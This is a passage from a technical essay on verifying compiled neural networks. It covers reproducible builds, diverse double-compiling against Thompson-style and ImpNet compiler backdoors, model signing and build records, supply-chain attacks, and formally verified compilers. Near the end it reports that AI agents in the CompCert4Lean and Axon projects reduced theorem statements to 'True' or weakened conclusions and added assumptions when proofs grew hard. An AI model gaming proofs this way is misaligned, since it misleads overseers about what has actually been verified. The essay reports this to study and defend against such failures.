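Some builds also run the network, for instance to find suitable units for quantization, so any variation in the network's results can change the build's output. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit, distinguishes getting the same result repeatedly on one machine from getting the same bits on different hardware. The "deterministic" modes of machine-learning frameworks provide only repeatability on one machine. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, PyTorch's own guidance doesn't promise identical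 bits across different GPU designs or PyTorch releases. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that PyTorch's documentation of which functions are deterministic may be wrong or incomplete, so users may have trouble finding out what to expect even on one machine.

Dietrich and White provide the best recent figures on builds. They collected 12,180 popular releases from the Python Package Index, the main public source of Python software, and tried to rebuild them with two automated tools, Macaron and OSS Rebuild. They left out 1,731 releases that contained compiled components, because neither tool builds those. The rest should have been the easy cases:

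| | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Rebuilt | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Identical to the published file | 1,092 (15.4% of those rebuilt) | 1,131 (19.1% of those rebuilt) |

Each tool reproduced only about one in ten of the releases it attempted. The study left out software with compiled components, which PyTorch and TVM both have. There seems to be no comparable count for neural network compilers, but these results give little reason for optimism.

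Most of the differences were harmless. One file in each package names the tool that built it, and another lists the hashes of all the other files, so changing any one file produces at least two differences. Dietrich and White wrote a program that removes such differences according to fixed rules and then compares what remains. Among rebuilds whose source matched the published package, 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's were equivalent to the published files under these rules. The rules then become part of the trusted computing base, because a careless rule could hide an attack. This is an acceptable risk for packages of readable Python. Safe rules would be much harder to write for machine code, where changing one byte can alter what the program does.

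Finding the right source can also be difficult. When Macaron rebuilt version 1.5.2 of the freezegun package, it produced version 1.5.1 because the package's build record pointed to the source from just before the developers changed the version number.

### Compiling the compiler twice

A successful rebuild doesn't rule out Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same malicious compiler. Diverse double-compiling addresses this problem. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler developed it in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tried it on real compilers.

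Wheeler's largest test used GCC, the standard C compiler on most Linux systems, and Intel's compiler icc. Suppose someone has a GCC binary and wants to know whether it matches GCC's source. The procedure is:

1. Compile GCC's source with icc. Call the result stage 1.
2. Compile GCC's source again, this time with stage 1. Call the result stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with the suspect GCC binary, bit for bit.

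Stage 1 will differ from the suspect binary because icc and GCC produce different machine code. But stage 1 and a clean GCC binary come from the same source, so they should behave the same way, even if one is slower, and should produce the same output when they compile GCC's source. Stage 1's output is stage 2, and a clean GCC's output is a copy of itself, so stage 2 should match the suspect binary if that binary is clean.

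If the suspect binary contains Thompson's backdoor, icc should not add the same one. Stages 1 and 2 are then both clean, so stage 2 does not match the suspect binary. Compiling GCC with the suspect binary alone would not reveal the backdoor, because the backdoor would copy itself exactly. Wheeler also used the method to detect a deliberate backdoor in a small Lisp compiler, which compiled an ordinary mathematical function correctly but altered a login program.

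A match proves that the suspect binary corresponds to its source if:

- icc translates GCC's source correctly;
- GCC's source describes a compiler that translates that same source correctly;
- nobody has tampered with the machines, the comparison program or the copies of the files.

Wheeler calls icc the "trusted" compiler, but it can contain malicious code as long as that code doesn't affect this particular compilation. The person checking can choose the trusted compiler after the attack, or write one in secret, so an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler that somebody might use and make each one produce the same backdoor.

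A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the problem may be in the binary or in the conditions of the test. Wheeler's work on GCC shows how often the explanation is innocent. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it was built. Wheeler then built a fresh binary of GCC 3.0.4, an old version, because icc could not easily compile several newer ones. That test failed too. GCC stored the name of the build directory in its binary, so both builds had to use the same name. GCC's build process also copied one of its libraries, libiberty, from the first stage instead of recompiling it at the second, so the finished compiler contained code generated by two different compilers. This problem took a long time to find, but once Wheeler had corrected the build process, the files matched bit for bit.

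The test covered only GCC's C compiler, and Wheeler treated the assembler, the linker and the operating system as trusted. The method can include them if their source is available, but this takes more work.

Neural network compilers need a slightly different version of the procedure, because they don't usually compile themselves. TVM, for example, is written mainly in C++ and Python. An attacker in Thompson's position would corrupt the C++ compiler so that it recognised TVM's source and added something like ImpNet. Wheeler's general method covers this case. Someone could compile GCC's source with an independent compiler, use the result to compile TVM's source, and compare the output with the TVM binary that users download. They could then use the verified TVM and the saved tuning choices to rebuild the model, and compare the result with the original model binary. Nobody seems to have published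 an example of this whole process. The Python part of TVM is easier to check, because users receive it as readable text. Clifford and colleagues made their change there, so a comparison with the official source would have found it.

### Hard cases

Diverse double-compiling doesn't detect a backdoor written into the compiler's source, because the binary then matches the source. ImpNet, for example, could be added to TVM's source as a new optimisation. Somebody has to read the code to find such a backdoor, and they may miss it. In a study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious addition to a model's graph.

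An attacker can also put the backdoor in the source for one release and remove it in the next. If the developers build the new release with the old compiler, the backdoor can survive in the new binary. Wheeler therefore recommends checking every release before using it to compile another one.

The test can also miss a backdoor when the two compilers share a compromised library or operating system, because the files still match if the shared software adds the same backdoor during both compilations. For a shared library, Wheeler suggests treating it as part of the compiler under test and rebuilding it from source, or running the test on a system that doesn't use it. Fully independent compilers can be hard to find. On Nvidia GPUs, for instance, PyTorch's compiler and TVM both normally rely on Nvidia's software to produce the final machine instructions, so comparing the two would reveal little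 about that software.

Nvidia's compiler is also closed, and the main obstacle to diverse double-compiling is that outsiders don't have its source. The test also requires a second compiler, but only for the language in which Nvidia's compiler is written. If that language is C++, several exist, even though no other company offers a full replacement for Nvidia's compiler. A vendor could give its source to a widely trusted organisation, which would run the test and publish the hashes of the matching source and binary. Users would then know that the binary matched some source, but they still couldn't read that source. Closed FPGA tools present the same problem.

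Clifford and colleagues urge users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. This is sound advice for a small model on an ordinary processor, but following it for a large language model would rule out most of the hardware people use.

Builds that vary from run to run are often the easiest of these problems to fix. The compiler that produces the final file has to be deterministic, but icc in the example only has to translate correctly. If a compiler uses random numbers, the user can fix the starting value. If it runs several threads, its developers can keep thread timing from affecting the output. Users can sometimes avoid differences caused by dates by comparing files in a format that doesn't store them. Automatic tuning doesn't affect a check of TVM itself, because tuning happens only when TVM compiles a model.

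If some variation remains, an honest compiler may fail the test. A match would still be good evidence, because it shows that a correct translation of the source produced exactly the suspect file. Wheeler warns against ignoring small differences, because an attacker may have chosen them and it can be extremely difficult to show that they are harmless.

### Starting from a very small program

The second compiler is also a large binary that another compiler produced, so someone could have corrupted it too. One defense is to start with a program small enough for a person to check completely. This seed builds a slightly more capable program from readable source, that program builds a better one, and so on up to a full C compiler. A backdoor like Thompson's has to be passed on by an existing binary, and the seed is the only binary this chain starts from.

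GNU Mes, a small C compiler and Scheme interpreter, is a step towards this. The GNU Guix operating system uses Mes to reduce the amount of unreadable binary code it needs to build everything else. According to Wheeler, version 0.22 of Mes helped halve that amount again, and the project's final goal is to build the whole system from source. In a related project from January 2026, Laurent Huberdeau based a reproducible C compiler and its supporting tools on the POSIX shell, the standard command language of Unix-like systems. Since many independent programs can run shell scripts, a user could repeat the first steps with several of them and compare the results.

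The developers of Mes also used diverse double-compiling to check Mes itself. They compiled it on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because all three systems used GCC, the same standard C library and the Linux kernel. The developers later repeated the test with a different compiler, tcc, though Wheeler found few details about it.

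A compiler built from a small seed can serve as the second compiler in Wheeler's test, as icc did, even if it is slow. The operating system and chip that run the seed could still be malicious, and somebody still has to read the source at every step. For a model that runs on an ordinary processor, the chain of builds could in principle extend from the seed to a C++ compiler, then to TVM, then to the model's binary. On an Nvidia GPU, the chain stops at Nvidia's closed compiler and driver.

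## Signed models and signed build records

Few people who download a model will rebuild it, let alone its compiler. Most can at best check a signature. A common format for signing models has existed since 2025, and software developers have an older one for signing build records.

### What a model signature covers

A published model is usually a folder of weights, configuration files and other data. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format for signing these folders. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). It stores the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

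A user's program later hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature. Missing and added files matter as well as changed ones, so IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to make sure they have every file of a Granite language model, and no others, before verifying it.

The manifest is part of an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open format for signed claims about files. Each statement identifies files by their hashes and makes a claim about them. In a model signature, the claim is roughly that these files make up the model, while in a build record it describes how somebody produced them.

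An OMS signature on the quantized neuron from the first section would therefore show who published the weights 127 and −64, but not that anyone derived them from 0.5 and −0.25. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, discussed this gap in July 2026 on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). The group wants to add claims such as "model B is a quantization of model A". At that time a signature file could hold only one claim, so a model with a long history would have needed tens of extra files. The group was working on a single file that could hold all the claims. One early proposal put each claim on its own line, but then somebody could remove an unwelcome claim by deleting its line.

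Several large publishers already use OMS. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, signs models as users upload them and checks the signatures on its servers. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Maruseac described automatic signature checking by frameworks such as PyTorch as something for the future, so for now users who don't check a model's signature themselves rely on the site that hosts it.

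### Signing without a long-lived key

OMS works with ordinary key pairs and company certificates, but its developers recommend Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore spares publishers from having to guard a private key for years:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub.
2. The publisher's program creates a new key pair. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the account.
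3. The program signs the manifest, enters the signature in Sigstore's public log and discards the private key.

The user then has to specify whose signature to expect, because anyone with an account can produce a valid one. In the command shown in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user gives both an identity and the login provider that confirms it. Maruseac mentioned that Hugging Face has several uploads of Meta's Llama models, only one of which comes from Meta. Security researchers posted others to show that a familiar name doesn't prove who made a model.

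A transparency log of signatures accepts new entries but not changes to old ones. Its operator regularly publishes a hash computed from all the entries to date, so anyone who kept an earlier hash can detect changes to old entries. The log also dates each signature, so users can confirm that the publisher signed while its certificate was valid. A company can search the log for signatures made in its name without its knowledge. But the log doesn't block such signatures, and users may install the signed file before anyone notices.

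### Levels of build records

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, specifies how to make build records and grades them by how hard they are to falsify. SLSA calls them attestations, but they are unrelated to the hardware-signed reports that go by that name in this field. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
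|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Against mistakes |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Against tampering during the build |

Level 3 hardens builds mainly by isolating them. Code that runs in a build must not be able to reach the secrets that authenticate the build record. One build must not influence another running at the same time, leave anything behind for a later one, or plant false entries in a cache that other builds use.

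### A chain from graph to bitstream

Suppose a company wants to run the neuron on a board that has both an FPGA and a small processor. A quantizer turns the original graph G into a quantized graph Q. A compiler turns Q into a binary B for the processor and a circuit description C for the FPGA, and the FPGA maker's tools turn C into a bitstream F. A different service carries out each step and signs a record of it. With H(G) for the hash of G, and so on, the records contain:

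| Step | Input | Tool | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | H(G) | H(quantizer) | H(Q) |
| Compilation | H(Q) | H(compiler) | H(B), H(C) |
| Bitstream generation | H(C) | H(FPGA tools) | H(F) |

A customer has a robustness proof about G and receives B, F and the three records. The customer's program:

1. checks each signature, and checks that it belongs to the service responsible for that step;
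2. hashes G and compares the result with the input of the quantization record;
3. compares H(Q) in the first two records, and H(C) in the last two;
4. compares the hashes of the tools with a list of versions the customer accepts;
5. hashes B and F and compares the results with the records.

The program has to hash only G, B and F. The customer doesn't need Q, C or any of the tools, so the suppliers can keep them secret.

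If an attacker changes −64 to +64 in the quantized graph on its way to the compiler, the neuron gives 0.852 instead of 0.348 at the input (1, 1). The compilation service hashes the altered file it received, so its record doesn't match the quantizer's, and check 3 fails. If the supplier started from a graph other than the one in the proof, check 2 fails. A modified compiler like ImpNet has a hash that isn't on the customer's list, and a binary swapped on the download server fails check 5.

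Check 3 also catches mismatches between genuine files, such as the new binary combined with last year's bitstream. Both have valid signatures, but the bitstream comes from a different C.

The customer also needs to know which records to expect. Otherwise an attacker could leave out the quantization record and present a shorter chain. In-toto solves this with a "layout", a file that the project's owner writes and signs. It lists the steps, who may sign each one, and which outputs must match which inputs.

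The checks cover only what the records list. The compiler's inputs include the kernel libraries and the saved tuning choices described in the previous section. If the compilation record omits these, an attacker can change them, and therefore B, without causing a mismatch. SLSA's format has a field for such dependencies, but the list's completeness is only best-effort, even at level 3. The records also don't show whether the board has loaded B and F.

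No public project seems to have a complete chain like this for a neural network. Sharif has proposed a longer chain in an Internet-Draft (a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force). It would run from training data through quantization to the model's individual outputs. According to the draft, existing measures protect individual stages in isolation.

### Accurate records of malicious builds

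The customer's checks never test whether the compiler produces B from Q. If malware on the compilation server replaces B with a backdoored binary B′, the service will sign H(Q), H(compiler) and H(B′), and all five checks will succeed.

SolarWinds, an American software company, suffered an attack of this kind. In 2020 it sent customers backdoored updates to Orion, its network management product. Investigators found that attackers had installed a program on the company's build server. Whenever the server compiled Orion, the program replaced one source file with a backdoored version and put the original back afterwards. The stored source code stayed clean, and the company signed the compiled updates as usual. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, notes that the backdoored libraries went undetected for months, partly because they had a valid signature. A build record from that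 server could have named the right source and compiler even though the compiled software contained a backdoor.

SLSA's isolation rules would have helped somewhat, because the attackers' program stayed on the server between builds and a fresh environment for each build would have removed it. But the rules protect builds from one another and assume that the platform is trustworthy. Attackers who control the platform can put their program into the template used to create every fresh environment. SLSA's draft *Build Env Track Basics* therefore also requires signed records for the template and its deployment. The template has to be built too, and if attackers compromise that build, its record can likewise be accurate but worthless.

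Independent rebuilding is a better defense against this attack, as it would have been against the one on Ultralytics. The altered source file existed on only one server, and only during compilation, so a build on a clean machine would have produced a different library. However, Orion would have needed a reproducible build, and the rebuilders would have needed its source, which was not public. SolarWinds could have run the second build itself, but the two builds would not have been very independent if the same administrators ran both servers.

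In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages on npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages, under the name of TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), they poisoned a cache that the project's release job used. Code from the cache then searched the job's memory for the token that proved the job's identity to Sigstore, and used that token to publish the packages directly. The packages had valid build records that pointed to the correct repository and release process, but SLSA's developers say the records did not protect users. The level 3 rules are aimed at both weaknesses, a shared cache and a secret that the build's own code can reach. Rebuilding the packages from the source named in their records would presumably have exposed them too.

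Neither defence would have stopped the attack on Red Hat in June. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers took over an employee's GitHub account and added malicious code to several repositories without review. Red Hat's own build process then produced at least 32 infected packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week. The build records were true, and an isolated platform or any number of rebuilders would have produced the same packages, because the malicious code was in the source. Users could have rejected the packages only by also requiring evidence that the source had been reviewed. Version 1.2 of SLSA has a separate track for such evidence.

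### Stolen keys and old files

Someone who steals a private key can sign anything in its owner's name until users learn to reject the key. The owner can revoke it, but then users have to decide what to do with everything signed with it before the theft. They can keep those older files only if they can trust the dates on the signatures. A thief can write any date into a signature, so the date has to come from someone other than the signer, such as the operator of a public log.

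Sigstore reduces this problem because its keys expire within minutes. Maruseac recommends it for this reason, since signers no longer have to worry about leaks and revocation. The TanStack attackers got around this protection by stealing the login token during the build. A publisher using Sigstore therefore has to protect the account and the build job instead of the key.

Revocation can be fast where devices are always online. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* reports that in November 2026 the company protected Firefox users within three hours after an incident at eMudhra, a certificate authority, was disclosed. The three hours don't include any time before the disclosure, when attackers may already have been using the key. A board in a factory with no internet connection might never receive the revocation.

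An attacker can exploit old files without stealing anything. Suppose the first release of the neuron's binary has a serious bug and the second release fixes it. The first release still has a valid signature and a complete chain of records, so an attacker who controls the download server can keep supplying it. To prevent this, the publisher can sign a short notice that names the current version and expires after, say, a week. A user's program then refuses to install anything without an unexpired notice. A device can also store the highest version number it has accepted and refuse anything lower.

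### When the signature algorithm fails

A signature also becomes worthless if someone finds a way to calculate private keys from public ones. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings don't affect the standards that NIST, the US standards institute, has set for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They name no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

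The statement therefore leaves open whether any model signature is at risk. Outsiders have tried to infer the answer from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) published three days earlier. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the algorithms the agency singled out that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These include P-256, one of the most common choices for signatures. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) fits this reading, since it announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement of 3 December names no algorithm either. News reports of 6 December, such as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule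 out immediate threat* (2026), added no technical detail.

If Valsorda is right, model signing is affected. When the OMS library came out in 2025, the Sigstore software it relied on created P-256 keys. An attacker who could break P-256 could take the public key from a publisher's certificate, calculate the private key and sign a different model. The attacker would also need a log entry from within the certificate's ten-minute limit, but could have forged one, because the log also used a P-256 key at the time.

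None of these inferences concerns hash functions. If hashes remain sound, the comparisons in the neuron's chain still work, and only the signatures need replacing. Each service could re-sign its old records with a new algorithm without repeating the quantization or compilation. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA recommends this approach for software in general, and wants organisations to set up new root keys, reissue certificates and re-sign software and firmware. The services would have to confirm that the records they re-sign are the original ones, which is easy before forgery becomes practical but may be hard afterwards.

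Adding a new kind of signature doesn't protect users whose programs still accept the old kind, because an attacker can forge the old kind. Valsorda argues that authentication in general is secure only when no vulnerable key remains trusted. But if programs stop accepting the old algorithm, users can no longer verify models that publishers haven't signed again with the new one.

Keys built into hardware may be impossible to replace. The NSA warns that devices may be unable to change the algorithms that check their firmware, and an FPGA that checks bitstreams with fixed circuitry has the same limitation. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) describes a similar problem with TPMs, the security chips in which many computers store keys. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA-2048, and RSA-2048 is much slower at signing. Garrett estimates that extracting a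 key from a TPM costs at most some tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in a TPM is still safer than a stronger key on a disk, but Garrett has no idea what breaking P-256 costs.

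## CompCert and seL4: proofs that reach machine code

A build record can identify the compiler that produced a binary, but it can't show that the compiler translated the program correctly. Researchers have proved this in two main ways. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved the compiler itself correct, which covers every program it accepts. The developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel, kept an ordinary compiler and proved that one particular binary matches its source. (An operating system kernel is the core program that controls a computer's hardware. It has nothing to do with GPU kernels.)

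### CompCert's theorem

A proof that a compiler preserves meaning needs a definition of meaning. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), Leroy defines a program's meaning as the behaviour an outside observer could notice: its inputs and outputs, and whether it ends, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong if it does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The notation S ⇓ B means that program S can show behaviour B.

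The strictest requirement would be that the source S and the compiled program C have exactly the same behaviours. Ordinary compilers don't meet it. The C language lets them choose the order in which they evaluate parts of an expression, so the compiled program may have fewer behaviours than the source. They may also delete a division by zero whose result the program never uses, and then the compiled program no longer goes wrong. Leroy therefore uses a weaker requirement:

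S safe ⟹ (∀B: C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

Here "safe" means that S can never go wrong. If the source is safe, the compiled program does only what the source permits, which is semantic preservation. A compiler Comp counts as verified if someone has proved that this holds whenever compilation succeeds:

∀S, C: Comp(S) = OK(C) ⟹ C preserves the semantics of S

The theorem also allows the compiler to stop with an error. Even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so the compiler's usefulness has to be tested separately.

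Properties proved about the source then carry over to the compiled program. Suppose someone writes the quantized neuron from the first section in C and proves that the code is safe and that, for inputs within 10 units of (100, 100), the output stays within 1910 units of 8840. Both results hold for the compiled code without further work.

### Matching two programs step by step

In 2009 CompCert translated C to assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions, in 14 passes. Each pass has its own proof, and the proofs combine into one for the whole compiler. The usual technique is simulation, in which the prover first defines when a state of the source program corresponds to a state of the compiled one. The prover then shows that whenever the source takes a step from a corresponding state, the compiled program can take matching steps, with the same inputs and outputs, after which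 the two states correspond again, so entire runs match.

Choosing the right correspondence is the hard part. One pass assigns a program's temporary variables, of which there can be any number, to the processor's few registers. Here is the neuron before and after that pass, with both inputs at 100:

| Source step | Compiled step | Register A | Register B |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 = 127·x1 | A = 127·x1 | 12700 | |
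| t2 = 64·x2 | B = 64·x2 | 12700 | 6400 |
| t3 = t1 − t2 | A = A − B | 6300 | 6400 |
| t4 = t3 + 2540 | A = A + 2540 | 8840 | 6400 |

Leroy's correspondence requires a variable to equal its assigned register only if the program may still read that variable. A correspondence that covered every variable would fail at the third step, where t1 is still 12700 but its register now holds 6300. The compiled program is still correct because nothing reads t1 again, and the proof succeeds once the correspondence leaves out such variables.

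CompCert uses an unverified program to assign variables to registers. A verified checker then confirms, among other things, that no two variables needed at the same time share a register. If the check fails, compilation stops. This is translation validation inside a verified compiler. Leroy points out that an unverified compiler followed by a verified validator gives a guarantee as strong as a verified compiler's. The drawback is that no validator can recognise every correct translation, and it has to reject any it can't confirm.

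CompCert's theorem starts after the parser has turned the C text into a data structure, and it ends with another data structure that represents assembly code. An unverified program prints this as text, and the system's ordinary assembler and linker produce the binary, so the proof stops slightly short of the file that runs. When other researchers tested 11 C compilers, the only defects they found in CompCert were in its unverified front end.

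### Checking seL4's binary

The seL4 developers had already proved that the kernel's C code meets its specification. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, that proof took 11 person-years. CompCert could have compiled the code, but its proof uses a different logic and possibly a different interpretation of C, so the two proofs would not have fitted together. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), instead compiled seL4 with GCC and checked the result:

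1. A tool converts each C function into a graph of assignments, branches and calls. The graph has two exits, one for a normal return and one for errors such as using a null pointer. The earlier proof showed that seL4 never reaches the error exit, so the later steps can assume this.
2. A decompiler looks up each machine instruction in a formal model of the ARM processor and combines the effects into a mathematical function. It also produces a proof that this function correctly describes those bytes.
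3. Another tool converts the function into the same kind of graph.
4. For each pair of graphs, SMT solvers look for equal inputs that lead to different results. If they establish that none exist, the binary function matches the C function.

For example, a C function that averages two numbers computes (i + j) / 2. GCC compiles it to three instructions, which add the numbers, shift the sum right by one binary digit and return. The solver has to rule out any i and j for which halving the sum and shifting it give different results. It works on the digits symbolically instead of trying all 2^64 pairs of 32-bit numbers.

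The match doesn't mean that the function computes averages correctly. If i and j are both 2^31, their sum is too large for 32 bits and wraps round to 0, so the C code and the binary both return 0. The proof about the source is meant to expose that error.

The paper accidentally includes a pair that the check would reject. Its C code for averaging eight numbers divides their sum by 2, but the machine code shifts the sum right by three bits, which divides it by 8. If all eight inputs are 1, the C code returns 4 and the machine code returns 1.

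Loops need extra work because a solver can't follow an unlimited number of iterations. If a loop runs at most four times, the tool proves that a fifth iteration is impossible and treats the loop as four copies of its body. For other loops, it searches for a relation between the variables of the two programs and proves by induction that every iteration preserves it. The first relation that passed a quick check was enough for 33 of the 43 loops, but one loop needed 84 attempts.

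The kernel had about 9,500 lines of C, which GCC turned into 11,736 instructions at optimization level 1. The results were much better at that level than at level 2, where GCC rearranges code more aggressively:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Function pairs | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Not attempted | 26 | 62 |
| Time for matching | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

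Most failures at level 2 came from loops that the tool couldn't match, so they aren't evidence of wrong code. Sewell and colleagues found no genuine compiler bugs. Most of the 26 functions omitted at level 1 control the hardware directly, and the source proof had also left them out. Three others were start-up functions with nested loops. The check also excluded about 600 lines of handwritten assembly. The researchers had to make a few small changes to seL4's source. Using level 1 made system calls 15–20% slower.

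Progress since then has been slow. Klein (2015) wrote on the project's mailing list in January 2015 that normal production builds used level 2, without a proof, and that the team was fairly close to changing this. Ten years later, *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) still listed level 2 as a goal, along with catching up with newer versions of seL4 and GCC. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced a binary proof for a 64-bit processor design. But in May 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* listed binary correctness for only one configuration, on a 32-bit ARM board.

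### Shipping the proof with the program

Validation of this kind requires the source, which a supplier may not want to release. With proof-carrying code, the supplier instead ships a proof that the binary has some agreed property, such as never accessing memory outside its own arrays. The customer can check the proof against the binary with a small program, without seeing the source or trusting the supplier.

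Checking such a proof is much easier than finding it. For example, the proof for a loop that adds up n products might include the fact that the array index is between 0 and n − 1 whenever the program reads the array. The checker only has to confirm that this is true on the first pass, that each pass keeps it true, and that it makes the memory access safe.

This guarantee doesn't require a signature. If an attacker alters the binary on its way to the customer, either the checker rejects the binary because the proof no longer fits, or the altered binary still has the agreed property. But the guarantee covers only that property. A binary with a backdoor like ImpNet's can stay within its own memory and still give the attacker's answer, so a proof of memory safety would not rule it out.

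### Proofs written by AI

The original CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. About three quarters of those lines were proof. With AI, this work now takes far less effort.

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that the coding agent Claude Code wrote in 34 days under one person's supervision. Axon has 38,188 lines in Lean, another proof assistant, and translates a small Fortran-like language into ARM assembly. Its proofs cover semantic preservation and show that it compiles every well-formed program, which rules out a compiler that rejects everything.

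In Axon, only the basic translation has a direct proof. Each optimization instead produces a certificate relating the program before and after it, and a verified checker discards the optimization if the certificate fails. An early optimization assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop always kept that value. The checker rejected it for loops that set the same variable to several constants, but allowed it elsewhere. Rinard could therefore change optimizations without redoing any proofs.

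In a larger project that followed in August and September, *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) translated the verified part of CompCert 3.17 from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. One expert directed many AI agents working in parallel, and the agents proved all 4,908 theorems and other proof obligations on the project's list. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. Porting an existing design is easier than inventing one, but the result is also easier to extend. In 24 hours of work, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra added three new optimizations to the Lean version and proved them correct.

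The agents translated definitions and theorem statements first and left most proofs for later. The first audit found 1,091 statements that the translation had reduced to "True". Such a theorem has no content, but Lean accepts a proof of it immediately, so without the audit the agents could have "proved" all 1,091. The project had built without errors, partly because its main file didn't import any of the translated modules.

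Another translated theorem, about floating-point numbers, had lost two of its assumptions, which made it false. The agents discovered the mistake when they found a counterexample. Proof attempts tend to expose statements that are too strong, because nobody can prove them, but a statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the original, so only someone who reads it will notice the mistake.

A weak statement is most dangerous in the final theorem. If a theorem halfway through the compiler were reduced to "True", the proofs that depend on it would fail, and somebody would probably notice. No later proof depends on the final theorem, so a mistake there could go unnoticed. So could a mistake in the definitions it uses, including those of C, assembly and simulation. For example, if the definition of simulation were so loose that any two programs satisfied it, the final theorem would be true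 even for a compiler that produced wrong code.

Rinard reports that when a proof became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the conclusion or added assumptions on its own initiative. Axon's definitions of the source language and the processor total about 700 lines, few enough for a person to review carefully. Rinard scanned them but did not audit them rigorously.

Wang and colleagues put far more effort into review, which used about 59% of the AI processing they recorded. Even so, 25 of the project's 166 units had no accepted result in the final review of the list of obligations, and the expert decided to proceed. The researchers also compared the new compiler with the original on more than 18,000 programs and found identical intermediate code every time. This is strong evidence that the agents copied the compiler faithfully, but the comparison doesn't test the theorem statements.

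### What each route leaves to trust

| Route | What the proof covers | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | C syntax tree to assembly syntax tree | Definitions of C and assembly; parser, assembler and linker; Rocq; the OCaml compiler that builds CompCert |
| CompCert4Lean | The same | The same definitions and outer tools; Lean and its compiler; another C compiler; a converter between the Lean and OCaml parts |
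| Axon | Its own syntax tree to assembly syntax tree | Definitions of both languages; parser, printer, assembler and linker; Lean |
| seL4 validation | Logical model of the C code to binary | ARM model; two proof assistants; SMT solvers; the unproved conversion in step 3 |
| Proof-carrying code | One property of the binary | Definition of the property; model of the processor; checker |

Every route also depends on the processor behaving as its model predicts, unless someone has verified the processor too.

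The seL4 method doesn't require trusting even the C parser, because the proofs about the source and the binary both refer to the parser's output. The solvers are a more serious dependency, and *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work towards repeating their reasoning inside a proof assistant.

CompCert's theorem is about the compiler, so someone who receives a binary from a stranger needs evidence that an intact copy of CompCert produced it, such as a build record or a matching rebuild. Thompson's attack is still possible, because a malicious OCaml compiler could put a backdoor into CompCert while building it. Translation validation examines the binary itself, so even a random number generator could serve as the compiler if its output happened to match the source, as Matt (2015) observed on the seL4 mailing list.

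A correct proof can also rely on an inaccurate model. Testing showed that Axon stored values in a register that macOS reserves. The proofs could easily have left this error undetected, because the processor model describes the chip but not the operating system's rules. Axon's model also treats a fused multiply-add, which computes a·b + c in one instruction, as two operations that each round their result, whereas the chip rounds only once. In double precision, with a = 1 + 2^−30, b = 1 − 2^−30 and c = −1, the model gives 0 and the chip gives −2^−60. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications and additions, so this instruction suits them well.

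### A neural network written in C

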